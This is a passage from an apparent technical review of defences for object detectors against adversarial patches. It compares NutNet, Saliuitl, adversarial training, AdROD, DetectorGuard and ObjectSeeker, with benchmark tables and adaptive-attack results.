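NutNet does far worse here than in the 2025 benchmark, and poor tuning is probably not the cause. According to its supplement, *Saliuitl* (2025) tried three block sizes and many combinations of NutNet's two thresholds, and the table shows the best result for each test. The measure is harsher than the benchmark's because it counts only images in which the attack had worked. On INRIA with one object attacked, the gap is much smaller in mAP, which on those images was 63% of its clean value with NutNet and 69% with Saliuitl.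 NutNet also leaves the patch area grey, while Saliuitl fills it in.

Saliuitl also had an advantage, because its small network was trained on attacked images from the same dataset, although with a different patch from the one in the test. Its designers ran the comparison, so the results are not independent.

For the adaptive test, Byrd Victorica and colleagues added the small network's suspicion score to the attack loss. Higher weights on this score made the patch harder to detect and lowered Saliuitl's recovery rate, but the patch also hid fewer objects. The attack did not target the filling stage. The same patches also lowered the recovery rates of most other defences, including NutNet, although the attacker had not accounted for those defences.

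### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights and leaves the image alone. It adds no separate component, so an ordinary white-box attack on the trained detector is already adaptive. This makes evaluation simpler, although a weak attack can still make the detector look more robust than it is.

Early attempts to defend detectors, such as Zhang and Wang's, greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) traces much of the difficulty to the backbone, the part of the network that computes the feature map. Starting from an adversarially trained backbone proved essential. Fast adversarial fine-tuning then gave much better robustness than earlier methods, without changing the detector's structure.

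That work dealt mainly with perturbations. *PBCAT* (2025) describes training against physical attacks, using examples that combine a patch with small changes across the whole image. The combination is meant to help the detector resist adversarial textures covering large areas, such as clothing, as well as patches. The training reuses intermediate results and needs about as much computation as ordinary training. The tests include COCO and the INRIA photographs of people.

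Other experiments show that training on a narrow range of attacks can protect a detector against only a narrow range. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector against patches on stop signs and then attacked other objects. The table gives mAP on clean COCO images at an IoU threshold of 0.5, followed by the attack's success rate. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly.

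| Defence | Clean mAP | Stop signs | People, square patch | Cars, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 72.8% | 58.7% | 91.3% |
| SAC | 55.8% | 72.8% | 12.4% | 64.4% |
| ObjectSeeker | 55.7% | 65.1% | 33.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 53.9% | 19.0% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| AdROD | 54.1% | 19.5% | 8.8% | 24.7% |

The adversarially trained detector protects stop signs well but lowers clean mAP by 2.3 points. For people with a square patch, it does worse than the undefended detector. A defender who trains on attacks therefore has to anticipate which objects and kinds of attack will matter.

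### Changing the detector from frame to frame

AdROD, in the last row, trains only on clean images. For every video frame, a small network turns random numbers into weight changes for the base detector, producing ten different detectors. Each receives its own version of the image, with the pixels shuffled within 4-by-4 blocks. A patch that hides a stop sign from the base detector should fail against some of the ten. AdROD keeps the boxes with high confidence and the uncertain boxes on which the detectors disagree most.

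Wu and colleagues used the stop-sign attack in the table to help choose AdROD's settings, so the columns for people and cars are better evidence. Because they did not test NutNet or DisPatch, there is no direct comparison between AdROD and defences that reconstruct the image.

Running ten detectors takes 13 times as long as running one. A faster version starts them only when an object that the base detector has been tracking suddenly disappears, and otherwise adds about 3% to the running time. In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against the full version and 5.8% against the faster one. In recordings from another team's vehicle, the rates for one patch were 31.0% and 34.5%, down from 75.9% without a defence. The faster version cannot react if the patch already hides the sign when the sign first comes into view.

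In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers in use. Wu and colleagues optimised each patch to hide a stop sign from the base detector and from either two or ten generated detectors. The most successful of these patches had a success rate of 25.7%, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary patch. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the detectors weakened the attack.

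These attacks were probably far from the strongest possible. With ten generated detectors, the patch succeeded in at most 32.6% of cases even against the undefended base detector, which it was partly designed to hide the sign from. The ordinary patch succeeded in 72.8%, so the search had evidently failed to find a good patch. Carlini and Wagner overcame MagNet's secret choice of autoencoder by optimising against 32 substitutes, and AdROD has not yet been tested against an attack that succeeds on as many.

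AdROD defends only against attacks on real objects. Wu and colleagues say that defending against false objects would require another mechanism, such as checking whether an object exists or fits its context.

### What a certified defence guarantees

All the results above depend on the attacks tested. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that, for certain images, no patch within stated limits can succeed, whatever its pattern. DetectorGuard (2021) has such a proof against hiding attacks.

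DetectorGuard runs a second network alongside the object detector. This network checks many small windows of the image separately for parts of objects, so a small patch can affect only a limited number of windows. DetectorGuard raises an alarm if the second network detects an object in enough windows where the detector reports no box.

Suppose a person appears in 40 windows, a patch of the permitted size can affect at most 25 of them, and an alarm requires 10. Even if the patch blanks out all 25, the other 15 are enough for an alarm. Either the detector reports the person or the alarm sounds, whether or not the attacker knows about the defence. If the person appears in only 30 windows, as few as 5 may remain. An attack on that image might still fail, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

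The guarantee often excludes small or distant people, because they appear in too few windows, and it does not cover larger patches, false objects or wrong labels. It also ensures only an alarm, not a correct box. None of the reconstruction defences for detectors has a guarantee even this limited. The distance bound for ABS applies only to images of single digits.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee depends on some of its partly covered images excluding the patch. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker both need the maximum number and size of patches to be set in advance, so Zheng and colleagues tested them with one attack and at most two patches in the scene. On YOLOv3 with one patch, the AP for people was 68.5% with DetectorGuard, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet.

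These scores give the average result against one known attack, so they do not measure what certification adds, which is coverage of every permitted attack on some of the images. They are also a poor measure of DetectorGuard, because an alarm does not restore a missing box, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they turned its alarms into an AP score.

Although ObjectSeeker had a high recovery rate in the Saliuitl tests, Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that it often reports the same object twice or adds objects that are not there. Wu and colleagues measured its running time at about 97 times that of the undefended detector, and Zheng and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches it must cover.
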